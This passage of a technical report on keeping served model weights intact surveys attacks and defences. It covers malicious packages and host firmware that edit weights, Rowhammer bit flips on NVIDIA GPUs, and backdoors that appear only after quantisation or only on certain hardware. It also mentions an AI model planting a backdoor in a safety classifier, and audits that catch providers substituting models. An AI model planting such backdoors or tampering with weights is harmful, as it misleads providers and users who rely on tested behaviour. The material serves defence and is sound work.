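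Attackers have already put malicious code into Python packages that AI developers use. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two versions of the package lightning that, in April 2026, stole credentials as soon as a program imported them. A month earlier, a compromised release of LiteLLM ran its malicious code whenever Python started, before any application code ran. Both attacks stole credentials and did not alter model weights, but code running this way could have done so.

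The Stealthium test used a small model with a handful of questions and answers, and the testers activated the attack themselves, so it provides little evidence of how well an edit would stay hidden in a large model. But the access it relied on exists for models of any size, because any code in the serving process can write to the weights.

### Edits from the host machine

An attacker can also reach the weights from outside the serving process. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) describes a demonstration on an NVIDIA computing platform, which Eclypsium published in October 2026 with NVIDIA as its partner. The researchers changed weights remotely to make a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports another example, in which an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking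 immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

According to Kalaycı's *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (2026), the attacker needs a foothold in one of two components. One is the data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, which can read and change the machine's memory. The other is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when it is switched off. A skilled attacker could compromise either. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and built nine working exploits.

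Certain security settings also have to be off. NVIDIA responded to the demonstration by saying that strong memory-access protections block this route. The usual protection is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Eclypsium replied, in effect, that such controls work only if operators configure them properly. Both claims seem right, so a provider can check these settings on every server.

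Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. Eclypsium's report also describes a less obvious use of the attack, making a small change so that a coding model chooses an unsafe software library or weakens its certificate checks.

Eclypsium and Stealthium sell defences against the attacks they demonstrated, and NVIDIA announced a new security platform at about the same time, so all three benefit if customers take the danger seriously. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed Eclypsium's work at CNN's request and found it credible.

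### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge can leak from the cells in neighbouring rows, flipping some of their bits. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to alter a victim's data without reading or writing it, so ordinary memory permissions don't prevent the attack. Because the memory regularly refreshes its charges, the attacker has to cause enough leakage between refreshes to flip a bit.

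Researchers had studied Rowhammer in computers' main memory for years before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first showed it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's permission to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, for example where a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one card. Error correction was off in the tests, and some cloud providers let customers turn it off.

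The attack produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory it targeted, but a single flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points across five image-recognition models. In the worst case, accuracy fell from about 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*.

One flip can do this much damage because some of the bits in a 16-bit floating-point number hold an exponent, which sets the number's size. In the common FP16 format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.045 becomes about 2,950, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

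Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two other teams that independently used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the host computer, including all of its memory. Both teams used NVIDIA cards of the same generation as the A6000. Their attacks worked only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default in the machine's startup settings. An attacker who controls the host can write any weights they like, without depending on lucky flips.

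### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the GPU can correct one flipped bit in each small chunk and detect two. If three bits flip in the same chunk, the GPU can correct the data wrongly.

A toy code that stores each bit four times shows why. It writes 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111:

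| Flips | Memory holds | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | Reads 0 |
| 1 | 0001 | Corrects it to 0000 and reads 0 |
| 2 | 0011 | Finds it equally close to 0000 and 1111, and reports an error |
| 3 | 0111 | "Corrects" it to 1111 and reads 1 |

Real ECC memory uses far fewer extra bits, but it can fail in the same way. After three bit flips, the GPU may return a wrong value without reporting an error.

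Turning on ECC stopped GPUHammer, which caused too few flips to put several in one chunk. In August 2026 the same University of Toronto group published GPUThor, a much stronger attack. The researchers ran it for 24 hours on each of four sections of memory in four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). GPUHammer had produced 16 per gigabyte. GPUThor's flips included 387 cases of two in the same 16-byte chunk and two cases of three.

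The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the 387 double and two triple errors occurred with ECC on. The Hacker News' more detailed account says the researchers counted them with ECC off and tested ECC separately. In that test, a day of attacking one section of an A6000's memory caused 11 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it silently got wrong.

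The silent error matters most to a provider worried about its weights, because the model could keep running with a wrong value. But an attacker trying to corrupt weights this way would be easy to notice, because each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. These stoppages happened about once every two hours, and according to The Next Web, the GPU reports itself as defective within a day.

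The attacker can avoid most of that noise by attacking the host instead. On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers gave an ordinary GPU program full administrator rights over the machine by corrupting the tables that determine which memory a program may use. ECC often detects such corruption, but the attacking program can briefly use the corrupted data before the GPU shuts the program down (CyberInsider, 2026).

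No software update can completely fix the problem. The researchers say a full solution needs stronger error correction or better Rowhammer defences built into future GPU memory. They planned to publish the attack code on November 15, 2026.

### Does this affect data-centre GPUs?

Large models mostly run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. GPUThor reports no bit flips in HBM. NVIDIA likewise says the same attack patterns caused none on the cards it lists with HBM2e, a version of HBM.

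This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that HBM is immune, because the researchers developed their patterns for GDDR6 and a different kind of memory might need different ones. Lin and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work that caused bit flips in HBM2 chips using special test equipment instead of a program on a GPU.

The Next Web also relays a report that, according to the GPUThor paper, an attacker could still take over a machine with an A100, because the A100 uses the same class of error correction. Since the researchers saw no flips in HBM, this presumably assumes the attacker has found a way to cause them. On this evidence, Rowhammer is a demonstrated danger to workstation cards, including those that clouds rent out, but has not been shown to threaten the GPUs that serve most large models.

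### What a flip does to a quantised weight

Quantisation limits the damage from a bit flip in a single weight. In the earlier 8-bit example, the weight 0.047 became the whole number 7, with a scale of about 0.00646. The computer stores 7 as 00000111. In the usual format for signed numbers, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from left to right.

| Bit that flips | Stored bits | Whole number | Restored weight |
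|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00000111 | 7 | 0.045 |
| Worth 1 | 00000110 | 6 | 0.039 |
| Worth 64 | 01000111 | 71 | 0.458 |
| Worth −128 | 10000111 | −121 | −0.781 |

The worst bit flip changes a small positive weight into a large negative one. But any flip leaves the stored integer between −128 and 127, so the restored weight stays between about −0.83 and 0.82. In 16-bit form, a flip could have turned the same weight into 2,950.

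The scale has no such limit, because quantised models store it as a floating-point number. Suppose it is in FP16 and its highest exponent bit flips. The scale rises from 0.00646 to about 423, and every weight that uses it grows by the same factor:

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored before the flip | Restored after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 127 | 0.82 | 53,740 |
| −0.31 | −48 | −0.31 | −20,311 |
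| 0.047 | 7 | 0.045 | 2,962 |
| 0.045 | 7 | 0.045 | 2,962 |

One bit flip in the scale ruins all four weights without changing any of the stored whole numbers. In a format with one scale per 128-by-128 block, the same flip would ruin 16,384 weights. A provider that re-hashes its loaded weights must therefore hash the scales as well as the whole numbers.

Other small parts of a quantised model also keep their full precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that a random flip in a high-precision tensor of the image model ResNet18 typically reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a random flip in an 8-bit tensor typically had no effect. The 8-bit tensors hold up to 99.8% of the bits in the image models tested, so an accidental flip will nearly always be harmless, but an attacker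 can target the high-precision tensors.

### Simulated flips and real ones

In many studies of bit-flip attacks on language models, researchers change the chosen bits only in software and assume that an attacker could flip the same bits with Rowhammer. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) took this approach in *TFL* to find out how precisely an attacker could control a model's answers.

The method requires a copy of the weights. It searches for bits that, when flipped, make a chosen wrong answer more likely, and penalises those that damage the model's other answers. Flipping fewer than 50 bits changed the answers to selected questions in versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. In one example, a model gave William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answered unrelated questions correctly.

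On real hardware, an attacker can flip a chosen bit only if it is stored in a cell that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, and such cells are rare. In GPUHammer's tests, about one bit in 500 million flipped. GPUThor makes chosen flips more plausible, since it flipped about one bit in 23,000 on the A5000 with ECC off. The attacker would still have to influence where the victim's weights went in memory so that dozens of chosen bits landed in vulnerable cells.

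Abumandour and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty with an attack called CoarseHammer, which can use a bit flip anywhere in a model's small high-precision tensors. For language models, these include the normalisation weights, which keep the numbers passing between layers at a manageable size. The attacker needs to know the model's structure but not its weights, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent the attack.

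CoarseHammer was first tested in simulated memory with just one vulnerable bit in every 100 million. It reduced models to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks that depend on particular bits never succeeded. It was then tested using real Rowhammer flips in a server's main memory, not on a GPU. The median accuracy of all ten models, four of them language models, fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

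| Study | Models | How the bits changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 5 image models | Rowhammer in GPU memory, ECC off | One flip cut accuracy by 56–80 percentage points |
| Guo and colleagues | Versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama | Simulation | Fewer than 50 flips changed selected answers |
| Abumandour and colleagues, ideal case | 6 image and 4 language models | Simulation | Reduced to guessing in 81.5–100% of runs, with a median of 24 flips or fewer |
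| Abumandour and colleagues, real server | The same 10 models | Rowhammer in main memory | Median accuracy within 2.2 percentage points of guessing |

The attacks that used real bit flips in these studies damaged the models so badly that an operator could detect it by regularly asking a few questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues' attack would be much harder to notice, but they only simulated it. This gives providers little reassurance, because an attacker who uses Rowhammer to gain control of the host can then make the same precise changes with ordinary software.

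### Error correction and separate GPUs

ECC is the obvious first defence against Rowhammer, and it also corrects accidental flips. Lin and colleagues report that on cards with GDDR memory, it can slow the GPU and leaves less memory for the model. GPUThor showed that ECC can miss three flips in one chunk. ECC also doesn't stop software from editing weights, because it checks only that memory returns what a program last wrote, and an attacker's program can write a new weight with valid check bits.

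NVIDIA recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. GPUThor advises treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as a possible attack. This monitoring adds little overhead, since the GPU already counts the errors.

Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU, so a provider can also refuse to share GPUs between customers. This may cost nothing extra for a 140 GB model, because the model and its users' conversations can fill several GPUs. It is more expensive for a small model that needs only part of a GPU, and for cloud companies that sell shared GPU time. Separate GPUs don't help if the attacker's code arrives in a software package or runs in a sandbox on the provider's own machine.

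### Hashing the loaded weights again

A provider can detect changes in GPU memory by regularly hashing the loaded weights. Unlike ECC, this catches software edits as well as bit flips. If a GPU can hash its 17.5 GB share of the model in about a third of a second, as estimated earlier, a check every minute would use about 0.6% of its time, and an hourly check about 0.01%.

Less frequent checks leave altered weights in use for longer. If an attacker makes a lasting change at a random time, an hourly check will find it after half an hour on average. An attacker who can write to memory at will could also change the weights for one request and restore them before the next check. Checking at unpredictable times makes this riskier for the attacker but doesn't rule it out.

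The expected digests must come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. If a server computes its own reference digests just after loading, it might hash weights that have already been altered and accept them from then on. The Stealthium package, for example, changed the weights while the model was being prepared to answer questions. Computing and signing the digests for each GPU's slice on a trusted machine avoids this problem.

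Malicious code in the serving process, or an attacker who controls the host, could alter the hashing routine so that it always returns the expected digest. Running the hashing in a separate program with its own permissions gives more protection against a malicious package, but not against a compromised kernel. Attestation alone doesn't solve this either, because it describes how the machine started. Periodic hashing is therefore strong against Rowhammer and accidental faults, useful against a careless intruder, and weak against someone who controls the machine.

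The check covers only what the provider chooses to hash. According to Eclypsium's report, adapters, system prompts and other working data are also in memory, and changing them can change the model's answers too.

A provider that uses a Merkle tree can compare the changed block with the approved weights to look for a cause. A single different bit probably means a memory fault or Rowhammer, while changes throughout one matrix suggest a deliberate edit.

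### Reloading the model

Reloading the weights from verified files replaces everything in GPU memory, so it removes any change, detected or not. A provider could do it on a schedule, one server at a time. Each server would stop serving during its reload, for about 20 seconds if it reads 140 GB from a fast drive, or several minutes if the model is very large.

To be sure of removing a change, the provider has to clear the old weights and load new ones from files it has checked. SGLang's Weight Cache Daemon, described earlier, keeps weights in GPU memory when the engine restarts, so restarting only the engine would reconnect it to the altered weights. A server that copies its weights from another GPU could also receive an altered version and pass it on.

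Reloading the weights doesn't remove whatever altered them. A malicious package will make the same edit at the next load, and a memory cell that flipped once may flip again. After a failed check, the operator should first save a copy of the altered weights for investigation, since a reload would overwrite them, and then take the server out of service.

### Making flips less harmful

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) proposes changing the model so that bit flips do less damage. Liu and Chen first flipped random bits in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three in every 10,000. Most of the 500 trials did little harm, but in 26 the model's perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

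They traced representative failures to weights that all multiplied the same input channel, one of the many numbers that pass from layer to layer. This channel reached values of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip that changes a weight by 0.83, the worst case in the 8-bit example, causes an error of about 5 in the layer's output when the channel value is 6, but only 0.17 when it is 0.2.

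Rotated Robustness spreads large values over many channels. If X is the layer's input and W its weights, the method chooses a matrix Q that can be undone by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), written Qᵀ. It then replaces XW with

(XQ)(QᵀW)

which gives the same answer before rounding, because Q and Qᵀ cancel. Spreading a value of 6 evenly over 768 channels would leave about 0.22 in each, so the same flip would cause an error of about 0.18 instead of 5.

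Liu and Chen saw no such collapses in 1,000 trials of random flips on the protected models they tested. An attacker who knew the defence had to change thousands of bits to reproduce specific failures that had needed only one flip. On an NVIDIA H200, the method increased storage by less than 0.6%. Processing a prompt took 5.2–14.1% longer, and generating each token took 0.5–9.8% longer.

These tests simulated flips only in the 8-bit weights of the model's main layers. They left out the scale factors and normalisation weights, where a single flip can do much more damage. An attacker using CoarseHammer would target the normalisation weights, so the method currently seems better suited to random faults than to a determined attack. It also can't detect a flip, and offers no real protection against software that can rewrite a whole matrix.

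The rotation also changes the stored numbers, so a provider that adopts it needs to add it to the recipe for the quantised copy and sign new digests.

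## What can go wrong when every hash matches?

A provider can sign its release, verify every download, rebuild its quantised copy bit for bit and re-hash the weights in GPU memory, and still serve a model that behaves differently from the one its testers approved. Matching hashes show that the bytes are the expected ones, but not how the model behaves once it has been quantised, run on a particular chip and connected to users.

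### Weights that turn harmful when quantised

Quantisation turns many different weights into the same stored number, which gives an attacker room to hide things. In the earlier 8-bit example, the weight 0.047 became the whole number 7. So would any weight between about 0.0420 and 0.0484, as long as the largest weight, which sets the scale, stays the same. The attacker uses this freedom in three steps:

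1. They train the model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, they work out the range of values that round to the same stored number.
3. They train the model again, this time to behave well, and push any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

The last step makes the attacker's published weights behave well. But they still round to the same numbers as the misbehaving model from the first step, so anyone who quantises them honestly gets that model.

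An attack from 2024 did this for formats with simple rounding. The common GGUF formats are harder targets because the software searches for each block's scale, and changing one weight can change the scale for the others, so the attacker can't calculate exact ranges. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues instead let each weight move only towards the value that the quantised copy would restore. A weight of 0.047 that is restored as 0.0452, for example, could move anywhere between those two numbers. They also froze the weights with the most influence on the scales, which left 75–82% free to move. About 80% of the stored numbers then stayed the same, which was enough for the attack to work.

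They altered Llama 3.1 8B separately for three purposes: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, and mentioning McDonald's in its answers.

| Version | Code with no detected vulnerability | Harmless requests refused | Answers mentioning McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Altered, full precision | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Altered, 4-bit | 20.0% | 24.2% | 86.9% |

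At full precision, the altered coding model looked safer than the original. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.7 to 64.6 after quantisation, so an ordinary quality test wouldn't have raised suspicion. An attacker could also target nine GGUF formats at once with a single set of weights. With four smaller chat models, the altered 4-bit versions complied with 75–94% of harmful requests, compared with 0–15% at full precision.

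The method worked less well on GPTQ, which it wasn't designed for. The share of secure code fell from 96% to 43%, but mentions of McDonald's hardly changed.

Re-derivation can't detect this. Companies are most at risk if they download someone else's model, test it at 16 bits and serve it at 4 bits. A provider that trains its own models is at less risk, unless an insider prepares the weights.

In a later attack, described in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) altered two translation models so that quantisation made them swap "enemy" and "ally" when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. The measured swap rate was zero at 16 bits and up to 85% after quantisation. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to train, and the attack carried over to a different quantisation method with varying success.

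The attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) needs only a malicious adapter. It works without changing the base model, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim will quantise that model. A provider that lets customers upload adapters could therefore serve a harmful combination of model and adapter even if the base model is genuine and the quantised copy is faithful.

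### Defending against these attacks

The most direct precaution is to run safety tests on the quantised copy as well as the original, as Dardini and colleagues recommend. These tests should catch any attack that shows up on ordinary prompts, as the three in the table do.

A provider can also add a little random noise to the weights before quantising them, which moves some of them outside the attacker's ranges. In *Mind the Gap*, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored the security of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001, and its quality began to decline at 0.001. Egashira and colleagues found these levels by testing several against the attack, which a provider can't do without knowing what the attack is.

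Noise also does little against a newer attack that plants a few huge weights. In the 8-bit example, adding a weight of 300 to the block would raise the scale to about 2.4, and all four original weights would round to zero. The attacker can thus choose which parts of the model to erase during quantisation.

In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested a defence that works on both types. Their software runs 50 ordinary prompts through the quantised model. At each layer, it also computes the full-precision weights' output for the same input and finds the directions in which the two outputs differ most. It then adds a small adapter that restores the full-precision output in those directions.

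| Defence against planted large weights | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 58.7% |
| QuantGuard, which adjusts the rounding | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small adapter | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full adapter | 0.3% |

The small adapter needs about 3% more memory. In a separate measurement, the full adapter raised the average size of four quantised models from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB. It reduced the average success rate of three attacks of the older type to below 4% in most settings, though the worst case was 11%.

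These results are promising, but the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters and none of the attackers knew about the defence. Seo and colleagues note that an attacker could design weights whose quantisation errors barely show on ordinary prompts, but they haven't tested this. A provider that uses the method must also add the adapter to its signed manifest.

### The same weights on different hardware

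Identical weights can give slightly different results on different chips, because of the same differences in arithmetic that can change a GPTQ copy. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

Such differences rarely matter unless the model is almost undecided between two answers. Möller and colleagues altered image-recognition models to be almost undecided about one chosen picture, then rearranged or slightly changed the weights until two GPUs gave different answers. They tried this on three models and five GPU set-ups, with 100 pictures for each pair. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time, except for one model on a pair of set-ups that computed identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance,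 but the attack became ineffective with more than four target pictures in one model.

In November 2026, researchers at the security company CertiK demonstrated the same danger in a language model (*Weight2Shell*, 2026). They connected an altered Qwen model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and typed a short greeting. The agent opened the calculator when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an A100. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 digests, and the model contained no code to check which machine it was on.

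CertiK traced the difference to numbers extremely close to zero, which the Mac's software rounded to zero and the A100's kept. The researchers had trained the model so that this rounding difference determined whether its output included a request to run a command. Opening a calculator is harmless, but an agent with permission to run commands could do much worse.

This demonstration used two machines, so it provides little evidence about how reliable such an attack would be across a fleet. Still, it gives providers a reason to run safety tests on every type of hardware they serve from. They should also retest after changing a driver or GPU library, because that can alter the arithmetic too.

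### Exact copies that don't work

A model can also fail without an attacker. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 327 GGUF files that were supposed to write code. Of these, 305 came from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and 22 were popular community files from Hugging Face.

Seven of the official files (2.3%) solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. The seven files didn't crash or give an error. One answered a request for a simple function with a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of it, but no working code.

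Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and all five matched tensor for tensor. So those files were what the conversion should have produced, and the conversion itself was the problem. Ollama had made its copies without calibration data. One 2-bit file solved no tasks without an importance matrix and 106–113 with one. But the same uncalibrated recipe worked on a smaller model from the same family, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the recipe alone.

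All seven failures were 2- or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. A provider that serves a large model at 8 bits is much less likely to have this problem. A missing chat template could more easily affect it. Patodiya found that two of the community files lacked one, so Ollama used a generic template, and the models solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

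### A serving fault at Anthropic

Large providers have problems of their own. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025:

- **Routing.** Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the system shared out traffic.
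- **Configuration.** A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
- **Compilation.** New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. The bug came and went depending on, for example, whether debugging tools were on.

None of these faults involved altered weights, so checking the weights' hashes on every server would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's tests also missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the answer right. Users' complaints were confusing because the three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms.

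Quality complaints aren't always caused by the servers, either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a later decline to changes to products built on the model and reports that the servers running it were unaffected.

### Test prompts before a server takes traffic

The simplest check on behaviour is to send each new server a fixed set of prompts and keep it out of service if the answers are bad. Patodiya's version uses 15 programming tasks and took a median of 30 seconds per file. It first flags any file whose model solves fewer than nine tasks, then compares the model's results with those of a higher-precision version.

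A working model can fail a check if the tasks are poorly chosen. Patodiya used only tasks that 23 working versions of a model had all solved. In 94% of random selections of 15 tasks from the full set, at least one working version would have failed.

The first stage flagged 39 of the 305 official files, including all seven broken ones. Patodiya gave 16 of the other flagged files the full set of tasks, and eight did well enough to publish, so some of the flags were false alarms. Patodiya also gave more tasks to 66 files that had passed, to look for broken ones the test had missed, and all 66 worked. But the sample was small enough that, statistically, up to 22 of the 223 files it represents could still be broken.

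Perplexity can be another quick check. The five broken files that Patodiya measured had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of the originals, while working 4-bit versions were within about 5%. But *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small quantised models, warns that perplexity can reveal unusable files but doesn't show which abilities a working one has lost. Some of the models in that study could still write rare words but could no longer define them.

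Testing each server separately would also miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error, which sent requests to the wrong servers. Some test prompts should take the same path as users' requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a tester needs to send about 370 prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Each prompt should start a new conversation, because Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

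### Auditing a model from its text

A customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model usually sees only text. If the weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy and check whether the text looks like the copy's output. But honest providers use different settings, which also change the text.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for detecting when a provider answers only some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses the trusted copy to score how surprising each response is. The test then adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are, because a different temperature shifts all the scores together. Some of a substitute model's responses still look odd after this adjustment. The test raises an alarm if more than five to eight of the 200 responses look odd, with the exact threshold depending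 on the model and the type of request.

The table shows how often the test detected a substitute that answered 10% of requests. Short responses had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
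| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

Mei and colleagues also ran the test on 26 services that they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Two earlier tests, adapted to the same conditions, never detected a 10% substitution in short responses.

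The test reliably detects a different model but often misses a quantised copy of the same model. Services that openly used 4-bit floating-point weights passed nearly every audit of short responses. In audits of long responses, the services running Qwen still passed every time, while those running Gemma were flagged 2–53% of the time. The test also flagged, in at least 79% of audits, a service that adds its own hidden instructions, so a flag doesn't prove that the weights are wrong.

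*IRIS*, the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), has a similar problem. With a budget of 80 probes, it flagged a complete change of model 78% of the time and a small change of temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the genuine model 61% of the time when the provider had changed how much reasoning the model did.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers dishonest providers that try to evade these audits by recognising test prompts and sending only those to the advertised model. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that look like ordinary requests.

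### Comparing tokens and activations

A provider checking its own servers can run a stricter test because it knows every setting and can record more than text, but it still can't expect identical output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though the engine was set to choose the most probable token every time.

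The Token-DiFR method allows for that variation. To choose a token, an engine gives every candidate a score, adds random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, and picks the highest total. If the verifier uses the same seed, it should nearly always pick the same token, and in the tests it did so more than 98% of the time.

When the two disagree, the verifier measures how far its total for the server's choice falls below its highest total. Suppose its totals after "the opposite of hot is" are 9.41 for "cold", 9.40 for "cool" and 4.20 for "hot". If the server chose "cool", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but if it chose "hot", the gap is 5.21 and something is probably wrong. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for servers it trusts.

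Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration, and measured detection while allowing 1% false alarms:

| Fault | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 for the two smaller models |
| 8-bit storage of the conversation's intermediate results | 1,000–5,000 |

A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. However, it checks only that the right model could have processed the text, so a server could generate the text some other way, run it through that model and pass. The token method also checks how tokens were chosen, so it suits faults like Anthropic's compiler bug.

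Both methods work best when the verifier has the same hardware and software as the server. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several types of GPU as legitimate, the basic token method could no longer reliably detect two small faults in one of the models: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that affected 1% of tokens. A provider with several types of server should therefore keep a reference for each.

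Any test that allows for rounding can also miss a real fault. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) reports an experiment with five types of planted error in the final stage of a GPU calculation. The test suite missed four of the types in all 4,704 trials, including trials in which every output number was wrong.

### Choosing the reference

A comparison can find only differences from its reference. A provider that serves an approved 8-bit copy will naturally use that copy as the reference, because comparing against the 16-bit original would raise an alarm on every server. But if quantisation has activated a backdoor, the reference has it too, so the comparison will not detect it.

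| Problem | Do file hashes catch it? | Fixed test prompts | Comparison with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour after quantisation, on ordinary prompts | No | Yes, if they test the quantised copy for that behaviour | Only if the reference isn't the same quantised copy |
| Broken but exact quantised copy | No | Usually | Only if the reference isn't the same quantised copy |
| Behaviour that depends on hardware | No | Only with the right prompt on the right hardware | Only with that prompt and a reference on other hardware |
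| Requests sent to the wrong servers | No | Only if prompts take the same path as users' requests | Yes, with enough live requests and a visible effect on the output |
| Wrong temperature or a bug in choosing tokens | No | Only if it affects the answers enough | Usually, with enough tokens |

Providers therefore need both fixed prompts and comparisons. The fixed prompts should include safety tests, run on the finished copy and on each type of hardware. Comparisons are better at finding small faults in servers that are supposed to be identical.

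### Why a rare trigger can escape

All these tests can detect bad behaviour only if it appears during testing. If a backdoor responds only to a phrase that appears in one in a million prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker can easily choose a much rarer phrase, such as a random string of letters.

Without the trigger, the model can seem almost normal, as the BadEngram model did. Similarly, *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a backdoor that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 added by editing the weights of ShieldGemma 2, a model that screens images for unsafe content. The backdoor worked every time, while at least 98% of answers to clean inputs stayed correct or unchanged. The backdoor survived both 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that combine the two methods and need both quantisation and a trigger.

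Checking live traffic gives a somewhat better chance of catching a backdoor, because the attacker has to use the trigger at some point. If a provider re-runs 1% of conversations on a trusted copy, it has a 1% chance of catching a trigger used once and a 63% chance of catching one used in 100 conversations. The check works only if someone tampered with the server and the trusted copy is clean. If the backdoor was already in the approved weights, the trusted copy will tend to give the same harmful answer and the check will pass.

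## How can a fleet change releases without serving stale or mixed weights?

When a provider replaces its approved release, the old weights remain for a while on disks, in caches and in GPU memory across the fleet. Their signature is still valid, so a server that only checks files against a signed manifest will accept them.

Without signatures, a server can't distinguish an update from an attack. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of the AI models on Apple devices, found eleven model files that Apple had marked as updatable. By design, a training program on the device can replace their weights, for example to adapt to the user. Because nothing checks a signature, such an update looks the same as tampering at the file level.

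### Rollback, freezing and mixing

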